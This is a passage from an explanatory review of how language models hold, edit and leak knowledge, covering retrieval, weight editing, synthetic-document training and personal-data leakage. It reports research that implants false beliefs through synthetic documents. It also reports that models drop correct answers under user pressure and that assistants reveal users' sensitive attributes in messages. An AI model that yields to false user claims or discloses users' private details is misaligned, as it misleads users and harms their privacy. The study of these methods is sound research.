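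| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

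The instruction usually mattered most. All five models followed the document every time when told to use only the document, but Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely followed it when told to use their own knowledge. The false sentence and the weights were the same in both cases, so the difference was in inference behaviour. However, the models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so many of the answers they dropped in favour of the document's were also wrong.

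Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge works less well when the supplied text is more persuasive. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 this instruction and tested it with longer passages, on questions for which real documents support different answers. The model kept its original view 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when an implausible passage contradicted it, and only 33.7% when a plausible passage did. GPT-5.2 also sometimes failed to follow the opposite instruction, to use only the passage. It scored about 31 percentage points lower when an implausible passage contradicted its belief than when the passage agreed.

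The kind of fact also affects whether supplied text changes a model's answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is least likely to change answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predict resistance better than fame does. Jeripity Venkata found fame to be the better predictor, but mainly tested stable facts, such as who directed a film.

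### One question in three situations

Suppose the bridge opened in 1931 and the town's website has a page that gives the year.

If the model never learned the bridge's opening date, the retrieved page supplies it. A model can also use knowledge that developers left out of its training data this way, if a document provides it. In a new conversation without the page, the model will lack the date again. If the search finds only a page about the bridge's repairs in 1958, the model should abstain, but it may give 1958 as the opening year.

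If a model's weights hold a date but the model fails to recall it, supplying a page that states the date produces the same correct answer as it would if the weights lacked the date, though rewording the question might have been enough. The model can fail to recall the date again once the page is removed.

In the third situation, the model correctly answers 1931 and the user insists on 1934. The model already has the fact, so the page only adds evidence for it. That evidence may help the model defend its answer, or give a doubtful user something to check. But the user's claim is also text in the prompt, and Jeripity Venkata's results show that models often abandon an answer when a user presents a contrary source. The experiment didn't include a correct page alongside the false claim, so it can't show how much such a page would help. If the model searches for "bridge opened 1934", it may find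 a page that repeats the user's mistake.

### Training a model to use what it finds

Retrieval supplies content, but reading it faithfully is inference behaviour, which developers have to train separately. In experiments by Muhamed and colleagues, preference training improved refusal at every size of OLMo-2 they tested and more than tripled refusal accuracy in the 7-billion-weight version. Larger models refused more accurately in the OLMo-2 and Llama families but not in Qwen. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens improved its refusals by less than one percentage point.

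Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that included "I don't know", but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. A separate check worked better. It used a rating of whether the context was sufficient, together with the model's own confidence, to withhold answers that seemed likely to be wrong. With this check, the share of correct answers among those given rose by 2% to 10%.

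Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, used reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-weight model that searches Wikipedia. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model abstained on 1.2% of questions, and 55.9% of the answers it gave were right. They then set a reward for abstaining on each question:

reward = 1 − p^0.2

where p is the model's estimated chance of answering that question correctly, measured before this training. If p is 0.05, abstaining earns about 0.45, while answering earns 0.05 on average. If p is 0.5, abstaining earns about 0.13 and answering earns 0.5. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model abstains too often and raises it when it abstains too rarely.

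With this reward, the model abstained on 19.2% of questions and got 66.2% of the questions it answered right. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from 55.2% to 52.9%. Both versions searched the same Wikipedia collection, so the greater reliability came from changed behaviour.

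## Changing a stored fact by editing weights

Knowledge editing, unlike retrieval, is meant to make a correction that lasts beyond one conversation. It relies on a theory of how the network produces a fact.

### Feed-forward layers as key–value memories

Current language models are transformers, in which every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part then processes each position separately. The feed-forward parts hold about two thirds of the weights in these layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work as memories:

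FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

Here x is the vector for one position, and K and V are weight matrices. Each row of K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. The layer takes the dot product of x with every key, and the function f typically sets negative results to zero. This gives each key a coefficient that is large when x matches it. The layer then multiplies each value by its key's coefficient and adds up the results.

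Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that produced the largest coefficients. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every key's passages. One key in the top layer, for instance, responded to passages about television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word of its key's top passage up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

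A fact probably does not have its own key and value. A typical text activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any individual memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what these layers do.

### Causal tracing

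*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looks for the point in the network where a fact becomes available. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end with "Seattle". The first run records all the activations. The second adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". The third keeps the noise but restores one recorded activation. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that activation carries information about the fact.

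They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6 points.

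Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers look up a subject's properties once the model has read the subject's full name. Attention in higher layers then copies this information to the position where the model produces the answer.

### The rank-one edit

To test this hypothesis, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes the second feed-forward matrix, W, in one middle layer. In this method, a key k is the whole vector of coefficients that a subject produces, and the value is the layer's output for it, Wk. The edit is

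W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- W' is the edited matrix.
- k\* is the key for the subject of the edit.
- v\* is the value that the layer should output for that subject.
- C records which directions keys commonly take, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text.
- Λ is the difference between the desired and current values, scaled so that the correction is exact.

Multiplying the edited matrix by k\* shows that the edit works:

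W'k\* = Wk\* + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*

The edit also changes the outputs for other keys, and C reduces this effect for common keys. Suppose keys have only two components, k\* is (1, 1), and C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because ordinary text uses the first component much more. Then C⁻¹k\* is (1/9, 1). The output for a common key, (1, 0), changes by 10% as much as the output for k\*, compared with 50% without C. The output for the rare key (0, 1) changes by 90% as much, compared with 50% without C.

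To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, Meng and colleagues first compute the key for "Space Needle" by putting short random texts before the name and averaging the coefficients at its last token. Next, with the weights fixed, they search for an output vector, v\*, that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's completions of "The Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that it still describes the Space Needle as a tower. Finally, they use the formula to change W. When the edited model processes the name, the layer outputs v\*, which later layers turn into "Paris".

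Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts to which models initially assign low probability. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for nearly every edited prompt and for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did worse, with 87.9% on rewordings and 40.4% on similar subjects. ROME's edits work in one direction only, so after an edit changes a landmark's city, a second edit is needed to change the answer to a question that names the city and asks for the landmark.

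ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). Other methods, such as GRACE, keep the new facts in a separate memory and leave the original weights unchanged.

### Whether an edit shows where the model stores a fact

ROME's success seems to support the idea that the middle layers store facts. Causal tracing points to these layers, and Meng and colleagues found that edits also generalize best there. If a fact were stored elsewhere, changing these weights should not replace it so effectively.

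However, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this agreement holds only for averages over many facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and traced each one separately. They used ROME to replace each fact at nine different layers and measured the increase in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best in the layers that tracing identifies.

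They found no such relationship. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing may have explained little of the variation in ROME's success because there was little to explain. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and with edits that erased or strengthened a fact, tracing still never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in success. ROME's success in so many layers also weakens the original argument, since editing other layers can easily replace a fact that tracing finds in only a few. Hase and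 colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from the rest.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention can produce the expected answer by activating a dormant pathway, which normally has no effect on the output. They link this effect to rank-one edits. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that well-chosen edits at random locations can be as effective as training the full model. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence of location.

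Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) defend localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, but they choose the location differently, editing only the components they identify as looking up facts. These edits worked across more question formats and were harder to undo by retraining the model on the original fact. So where an edit is made can affect how thorough it is, even if the new answer alone doesn't show where the old fact was stored. The counterfactual definition of stored content doesn't depend on this dispute.

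### Related facts

A change to one fact usually requires changes to others. If Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. Cohen, Biran and colleagues call these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They tested ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, with 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 invented changes to older ones. To isolate the ripple effects, they counted only edits that had worked and related questions whose underlying facts the model could already state correctly.

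The edited models answered 38% to 66% of the related questions correctly on average, depending on the model and the set of facts. They did well when a question used another name for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for the musician Prince, answering at least 86.8% correctly. They did poorly on facts that follow logically from the edited one, especially for famous subjects, which have more connections to update. GPT-J edited with ROME answered 53.8% of these logical questions correctly for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

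In at least 68% of the failures on related questions that Cohen and colleagues examined, the model gave a new wrong answer, produced unrelated text or declined to answer, rather than repeating the old answer. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing. For LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, this method scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average.

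Larger models handled ripple effects better, but *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still reports a significant gap between performance on questions about the edited fact and on questions about related facts. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses the term "surface compliance" for edits that change a model's answers without changing what it has learned.

### Why test scores overstated success

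Editing papers commonly report success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) show that much of this success comes from how the edits are scored. They edited models to correct their wrong answers to a set of questions, then tested them as ordinary question-answering systems. Across six methods, edited Llama-2-7B models answered only 38.5% of these questions correctly, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring.

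Edits are usually scored with teacher forcing. The test feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts each next token, so an early mistake can't cause later ones. The test also cuts the reply to the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors that follow. For example, one edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating the name.

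Yang, Sun and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions, changing these conditions one at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it, and the figures are percentages. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 |
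| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 |

For the three methods that change weights, letting the model decide when to stop caused the largest drop. Some of these failures come from inference behaviour, because the model produces the new fact and then makes the answer wrong by continuing. GRACE fails for a different reason. It works almost perfectly when the test repeats the exact prompt used for the edit, but hardly at all when other text comes before the question.

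Results were much worse after 1,000 edits made one after another, with an average success rate of about 9% across all methods and models. ROME's was 0.1%, and most answers to unrelated questions were wrong too. Fine-tuning had the highest success rate, at 23% to 53% depending on the model.

More recent methods improve on this. *HiEdit* (2026) makes 8,000 edits one at a time and reports average gains over the strongest earlier method of 9% on the edited questions and 11% in retaining earlier edits. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) traces fine-tuning's poor earlier results to a training procedure that finishes each edit before starting the next. With standard training, which goes through all the facts repeatedly, fine-tuning is competitive with specialised methods. Older methods still do badly over long series of edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*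 (2026) tests models both with teacher forcing and with their own generated tokens, and most of its scores for ROME and MEMIT are near zero.

### Correcting real errors

Many editing tests don't check that the model was wrong before the edit. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B already answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three common tests correctly. They built a new test from facts in Wikidata, a public database. For each of three models, they kept about 2,000 questions that the model had answered wrongly, so each model scored zero before editing.

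FT-M had scored about 100% on the older tests but corrected only around 60% of the verified errors in two of the three models. GRACE and putting the correct fact in the prompt gave the best results, and neither changes the original weights. Huang and colleagues measured these corrections with the same questions that had revealed the errors. When they changed the wording, GRACE did worse than the unedited model, which is consistent with its collapse in the tests by Yang, Sun and colleagues.

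Most of the other methods improved answers to differently worded questions only slightly, and some made them worse. Scores on questions that required several steps of reasoning mostly fell after editing. Side effects were also common. In two of the models, every method except FT-M and adding the fact to the prompt changed more than 60% of the answers to other questions about the same subject.

### Training on synthetic documents

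Most editing methods insert a fact as a single statement, whereas a model normally learns facts from many different texts. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates the normal process. Another language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the new fact as true, and developers train the model being edited to predict the text of these documents.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared training on synthetic documents with AlphaEdit, an advanced method for editing weights directly, and with the most convincing of 20 prompts. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, marked with a tag and mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to mention the new fact in unrelated answers.

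One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. The synthetic documents and the prompt usually made the model apply the false temperature in such tasks, but AlphaEdit generally did not.

The prompt was less effective when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept to the new fact, while prompted models often gave it up. Varying the length of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on implanted facts.

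The method works only partly when a fact contradicts basic knowledge. A model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. Probes could also distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, though not the most plausible ones. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary text, and the probes may have detected a trace of that style, so the probe result does not prove that the model holds the implanted facts less firmly.

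The comparison with AlphaEdit is not entirely even, because Slocum and colleagues had to break each detailed story into single sentences for AlphaEdit, while the synthetic-document method had 40,000 documents. They found that the variety of these documents was a major reason the method succeeded, which helps explain why fine-tuning on a few statements is a poor way to add facts. Changing one fact with synthetic documents therefore takes a lot of resources.

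*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a variant that requires fewer resources. It trains a model on documents consistent with facts listed in the prompt, to teach it to treat listed facts as true. This works better than an ordinary prompt, but repeated objections change the model's answers about those facts more easily than they do for models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. For now, training on many documents produces the most durable changes, while direct edits are still better suited to narrow corrections.

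### Which errors an edit can correct

Editing suits a false or outdated fact that a model states consistently, however a user words the question. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, although Jakub Pachocki has taken over the job. The error is in stored content, and developers know both the old answer and the new one. The same applies to a private address that they want to overwrite. Developers still need to check related facts and full-length answers after an edit. A fact that changes often may be easier to retrieve than to edit repeatedly.

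Whether editing helps is less clear when the weights already hold the right fact. In tests by Huang and colleagues, unedited models sometimes answered correctly when a question was reworded. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because the questions included yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions, but others probably indicate that the original error was a recall failure. An edit can correct the answer to one wording and still damage answers to other wordings that were already correct. Hase and colleagues tested edits that strengthen a correct answer, but only on facts that GPT-J already recalled. A successful edit also does not show that the fact was missing, since the edit itself supplies the answer.

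Editing can't be expected to stop a model from guessing. Each edit needs a particular subject and a correct answer, but a model that guesses also does so about subjects its developers have never considered. Meng and colleagues warn that a model goes on guessing even after a successful edit. When they edited a model to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit.

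## Leaked personal data: memorized or inferred

Before developers choose a remedy for leaked personal data, they need to know whether the model memorized the data or inferred it. Overwriting someone's home address in a model's weights makes sense only if the weights store it. But a model can give a person's correct email address without having stored it, and it can repeat a wrong one so consistently that it looks stored.

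### Four ways to produce a personal detail

Suppose a chatbot states something about Anna Berg, a fictional private citizen. It may be repeating a memorized detail, such as a phone number from her sailing club's website. It may be completing a pattern, such as forming an email address from her first name, surname and a common domain. It may be inferring an attribute from something she wrote. Or it may be inventing a detail about her, such as a criminal conviction.

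A model can infer personal details from ordinary clues, even about someone who never appears in its training data. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a post that mentions traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a price of 28 for karak tea and snacks, and watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The place and the price suggest Qatar, and the memory suggests a writer of about 30.

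The counterfactual definition helps separate recitation from pattern completion. If the sailing club had listed a different phone number, a model that recites the number would give that one instead. A model that builds Berg's email address from her name would produce the same address whatever her real one was. Removing her data from training would stop the model from reciting her phone number, but it would still guess her email address.

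Research has concentrated on memorization. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI privacy from the previous decade and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or with protecting users' chats from direct exposure. Fewer than 8% dealt with inference from clues, leaks through AI agents or the gathering of scattered public details.

### How much the prompt gives away

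Many studies count a correct email address as evidence of memorization. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, object that the prompt often comes close to spelling the address out. They measure this with an overlap score:

c(s, p) = length of the longest string that s and p share / length of s

Here s is the personal detail and p is the prompt, both in lower case and without spaces or punctuation. For an email address, the score is the length-weighted average of two scores, one for the part before the @ sign and one for the domain without its ending (such as ".com").

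Suppose Anna Berg's address is "annaberg" at Gmail, and the prompt is "name: Anna Berg, email:". The prompt contains all eight letters of "annaberg" and, in the word "email", four of the five letters of "gmail". The overlap is (8 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 13, or 0.92. If her address were "skipper7" at example.org, the longest run each part shared with the prompt would be two characters, and the overlap would be 4/15, or 0.27. A model that produced the second address would probably have memorized it.

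Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models with 560 million to 13 billion weights. The models' training text is public, so the researchers could check which details it contained. They collected names that appeared with an email address and a phone number in 32 languages, and distinguished three kinds of memorization:

- In verbatim memorization, the model reproduces a detail when the prompt contains the 100 tokens that came before it in the training data.
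- In associative memorization, the model produces the detail from the person's name, sometimes with another of their details.
- In extractable memorization, the detail appears in response to a general request that names nobody.

The table gives the verbatim results for the largest model.

| Detail | Reproduced (%) | Average overlap when reproduced | Average overlap when not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
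| Email addresses | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Luo and colleagues controlled for cues by recalculating the hit rate using only cases whose overlap fell below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.5, the rate for email addresses dropped from 1.08% to nearly zero. For many of the correct phone numbers, the prompt already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

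Prompts based on a person's name recovered even less. The largest model produced the right email address in about 0.06% of cases. Gmail addresses made up roughly 80% of the successes across the three models. When the prompt named nobody, about 0.3% of the email addresses and phone numbers the largest model wrote were real.

Tests on personal details absent from the training data give stronger evidence for pattern completion than the overlap scores do. Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 further examples and removed every email address that occurred in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the models reconstructed the absent details about as often as details from the training data. Memorization can't explain the successes on absent details, and the similar rates suggest that it explains few of the successes on details from the training data.

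The overlap limit excludes guesses, but it may also exclude an address that the model memorized if the address happens to follow a common pattern. The few hits that remain at low overlap include two from the largest model, an email address from Belarusian text that had no overlap with its prompt and an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20. These two are better candidates for memorization than most of the other hits.

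Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies have substantially overestimated the privacy risk. Their evidence supports this for the kind of model they tested, which is older and fairly small. They also looked only at outputs, so they could not rule out that an attack on the weights might reveal more details. Even a low rate can produce many leaks, since the 0.3% of phone numbers that were real amounted to 2,074.

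### Verified addresses and phone numbers

Makhlouf and colleagues looked for memorized details in a different set of models and found many more. They used seven models with 70 million to 6 billion weights, all trained on data that included a public collection of emails from Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. They compiled a list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from this collection, then checked the models' output against the list.

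The checks confirm that counting plausible strings is misleading. One model with 1.3 billion weights wrote an average of 1,632 different email addresses per 5,000 replies, of which only 27 were on the list. But the largest model, GPT-J, produced an average of 374 listed addresses per 5,000 replies to prompts that contained no names or addresses. Across all the tests, the models produced 1,843 real email addresses and 1,091 real phone numbers.

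How often a detail occurred in the training data made a large difference. The table gives the share of listed details that at least one model produced. The last two ranges differ slightly for phone numbers.

| Occurrences in training data | Email addresses (%) | Phone numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2–3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 4–5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 6–13 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 14–49 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 50 or more | 26.9 | 26.3 |

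Makhlouf and colleagues point out that even a verified email address may come from a pattern, such as an employee's first name and surname at enron.com. The effect of repetition doesn't show whether a model memorized an address, because a model is also more likely to write a name it has seen often and could then build the address from it. The phone numbers are better evidence of memorization because a person's number can't be inferred from their name, although colleagues' numbers may share most of their digits.

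These results conflict less with those of Luo and colleagues than they first appear to. Enron employees' details recur in email signatures and quoted replies, sometimes dozens of times, while many private people's details appear on only a few web pages. The models produced three of the 1,806 Enron addresses that occurred once. They do seem to memorize personal details, but mainly those that are repeated in the training data.

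The risk of leaking memorized personal data also increases with model size. In one family of models that differed only in size, the average number of real addresses leaked rose from 6 at 160 million weights to 263 at 1.4 billion. Current models are far larger, and Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, found that production models hold some long texts nearly verbatim. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates of personal details before training, even if they can't find every copy.

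### Overwriting a person's details

When a model has memorized a private detail, its developer can train it to give a false one instead. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) first choose a harmless replacement, such as a different birthday or a street address that they confirm does not exist using a postal database. The model then writes roughly ten varied sentences that state the replacement as fact, and they fine-tune it on those sentences in the ordinary way.

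They tested the method on seven models and up to 500 requests at a time. After the fine-tuning, no model gave the original detail in response to direct questions, rewordings or indirect descriptions of the person, but the models could still answer questions about the person's profession and education. Ten sentences is far fewer than the 40,000 documents Slocum and colleagues used for each implanted fact, but a replaced birthday doesn't have to guide the model's reasoning about anything else.

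Ha and colleagues compared overwriting with two unlearning methods and with training the model to refuse. The first unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to make the original detail less likely. The second, negative preference optimization, treats the detail as a rejected answer. All four methods stopped the leaks completely, but their side effects differed greatly. The table gives the scores of Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion weights, on one test of everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and two sets of science questions (ARC).

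| Method | PIQA | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Overwriting | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Training to refuse | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of overwriting. Ha and colleagues set the other methods to give full protection, whatever the damage. They also left out examples of knowledge the model should keep, which developers often add to limit such damage. Overwriting has the practical advantage of not needing those examples, but a developer who had them could expect the other methods to do better than they did here.

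Overwriting also differs from refusal in what an attacker can recover. A prompt that bypasses a refusal can expose the detail behind it, but an overwritten model has no refusal to bypass. Ha and colleagues tried several attacks, including retraining a model on four of five overwritten details until it gave all four correctly. It still did not give the fifth. This resembles Deeb and Roger's retraining test, but retraining on only four details provides weak evidence that the weights no longer hold the fifth.

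The evidence that models leak home addresses is also weaker than it looks. Ha and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 for personal details of 28 public figures and reported leakage rates of 100% for birthdays, 58% for email addresses and 54% for home addresses. But they counted an email or home address as leaked if the model gave it consistently. A model that invents an address and then repeats it would count as leaking under this measure, and the confident errors found by Simhi and colleagues show that consistent answers can be wrong.

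This problem does not undermine the main experiments, in which Ha and colleagues checked each birthday against Wikipedia. Where a model gave unstable or nonsensical addresses, they first trained it on synthetic ones, so they knew which addresses it had stored. The experiments therefore show that overwriting can hide a known detail, but not how many real home addresses an ordinary model has memorized.

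Steering is another way to suppress a detail, but its apparent successes need careful controls. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion weights on synthetic medical notes that contained names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. They then searched 36 combinations of model, layer and type of detail for activation directions that would make these details less likely.

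Steering worked in 17 of the 36 cases when Lee and colleagues judged it only by the fall in the personal detail's probability. They then also required the detail to fall in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the effect to be at least five times that of an equally large push in a random direction. Only one case met all three conditions. In one layer of Gemma 2, all 20 of the other directions they tried suppressed names more strongly than the chosen one. A large enough disturbance can make a name less likely without affecting anything specific to personal data.

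### What an assistant's reply reveals

Some leaks involve no personal data from training. Many assistants keep a memory of the user's preferences and history and add it to the prompt when they write on the user's behalf. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines what other people can work out from the resulting messages. For example, if an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes, it may ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, and the recipient can guess that the user has diabetes even though the message never mentions it.

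The test covers ten invented users, ten sensitive attributes and ten routine tasks. The attributes include illnesses, religions and money problems, and the test counts only cases where the task could be completed without referring to them. A second model sees the assistant's reply and makes three guesses about the user. Huang and colleagues generate five replies per case and count a leak if any of them reveals the attribute. They also subtract from the leak rate the rate of correct guesses when the memory contains nothing sensitive.

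The table shows the percentage of cases in which a reply named the attribute or allowed the second model to infer it. The privacy instruction was for the assistant to share only the personal details the recipient needed.

| Assistant | Named | Inferred | Named, with privacy instruction | Inferred, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 | 26.1 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
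| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 | 55.7 | 2.9 | 27.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 | 61.3 | 14.7 | 37.4 |

With the privacy instruction, three of the assistants almost never named the attribute, but the second model could still infer it in 16% to 25% of cases. A case counted as a leak if even one of five replies was revealing, so these rates are higher than the risk from a single message. More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, which with the instruction was 29.4% at low effort, 25.2% at medium and 28.6% at high.

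Deleting training data would not stop these leaks, because the user's condition is in the prompt and the link between diabetes and low-sugar food is general knowledge that the recipient has too. Huang and colleagues found that deleting the name of the condition from the assistant's memory made no difference when they kept the surrounding records, such as a list of medical supplies. The leak rate for GPT-6.1 Sol after this deletion was 25.3%.

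The failure is in inference behaviour, because the assistant includes details that the task doesn't require. It could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the memory so that the assistant receives only what the task requires, or having another model remove revealing details before the message goes out.

### False claims about a real person

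Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT about himself. It falsely replied that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the same answer correctly gave his home town and the number, genders and ages of his children.

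In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed a complaint on behalf of Holmen with Norway's data protection authority. noyb alleges a breach of Article 5(1)(d) of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling the case, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

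The complaint combines at least two of the four events. The model invented the murders. The correct details may come from memorized text, though some could be lucky guesses. Repeating the questions in different words, and asking them about fictional people with similar names, would help distinguish memorized details from guesses.

The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (rectification) and, in some circumstances, to have data about them deleted (erasure). Both rights are easy to understand for a database with a row for each person. A language model has no such rows, so each right could mean several things.

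Erasing the correct details could mean leaving the source pages out of the next model's training data, or changing the current model so that it no longer gives them. According to heise online, developers can only block certain answers and can't delete data afterwards. The overwriting experiments suggest that developers can do more than block answers, but that doesn't settle whether such methods remove information from the weights or only suppress it.

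The training data probably contained no document accusing Holmen of murder, so erasure has no clear target in his case. Deleting the true details about him would make a future fabrication less convincing. It might also make one less likely, if the model then treated his name like the unknown names in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments and declined to answer. A name that stayed slightly familiar to the model could be especially risky.

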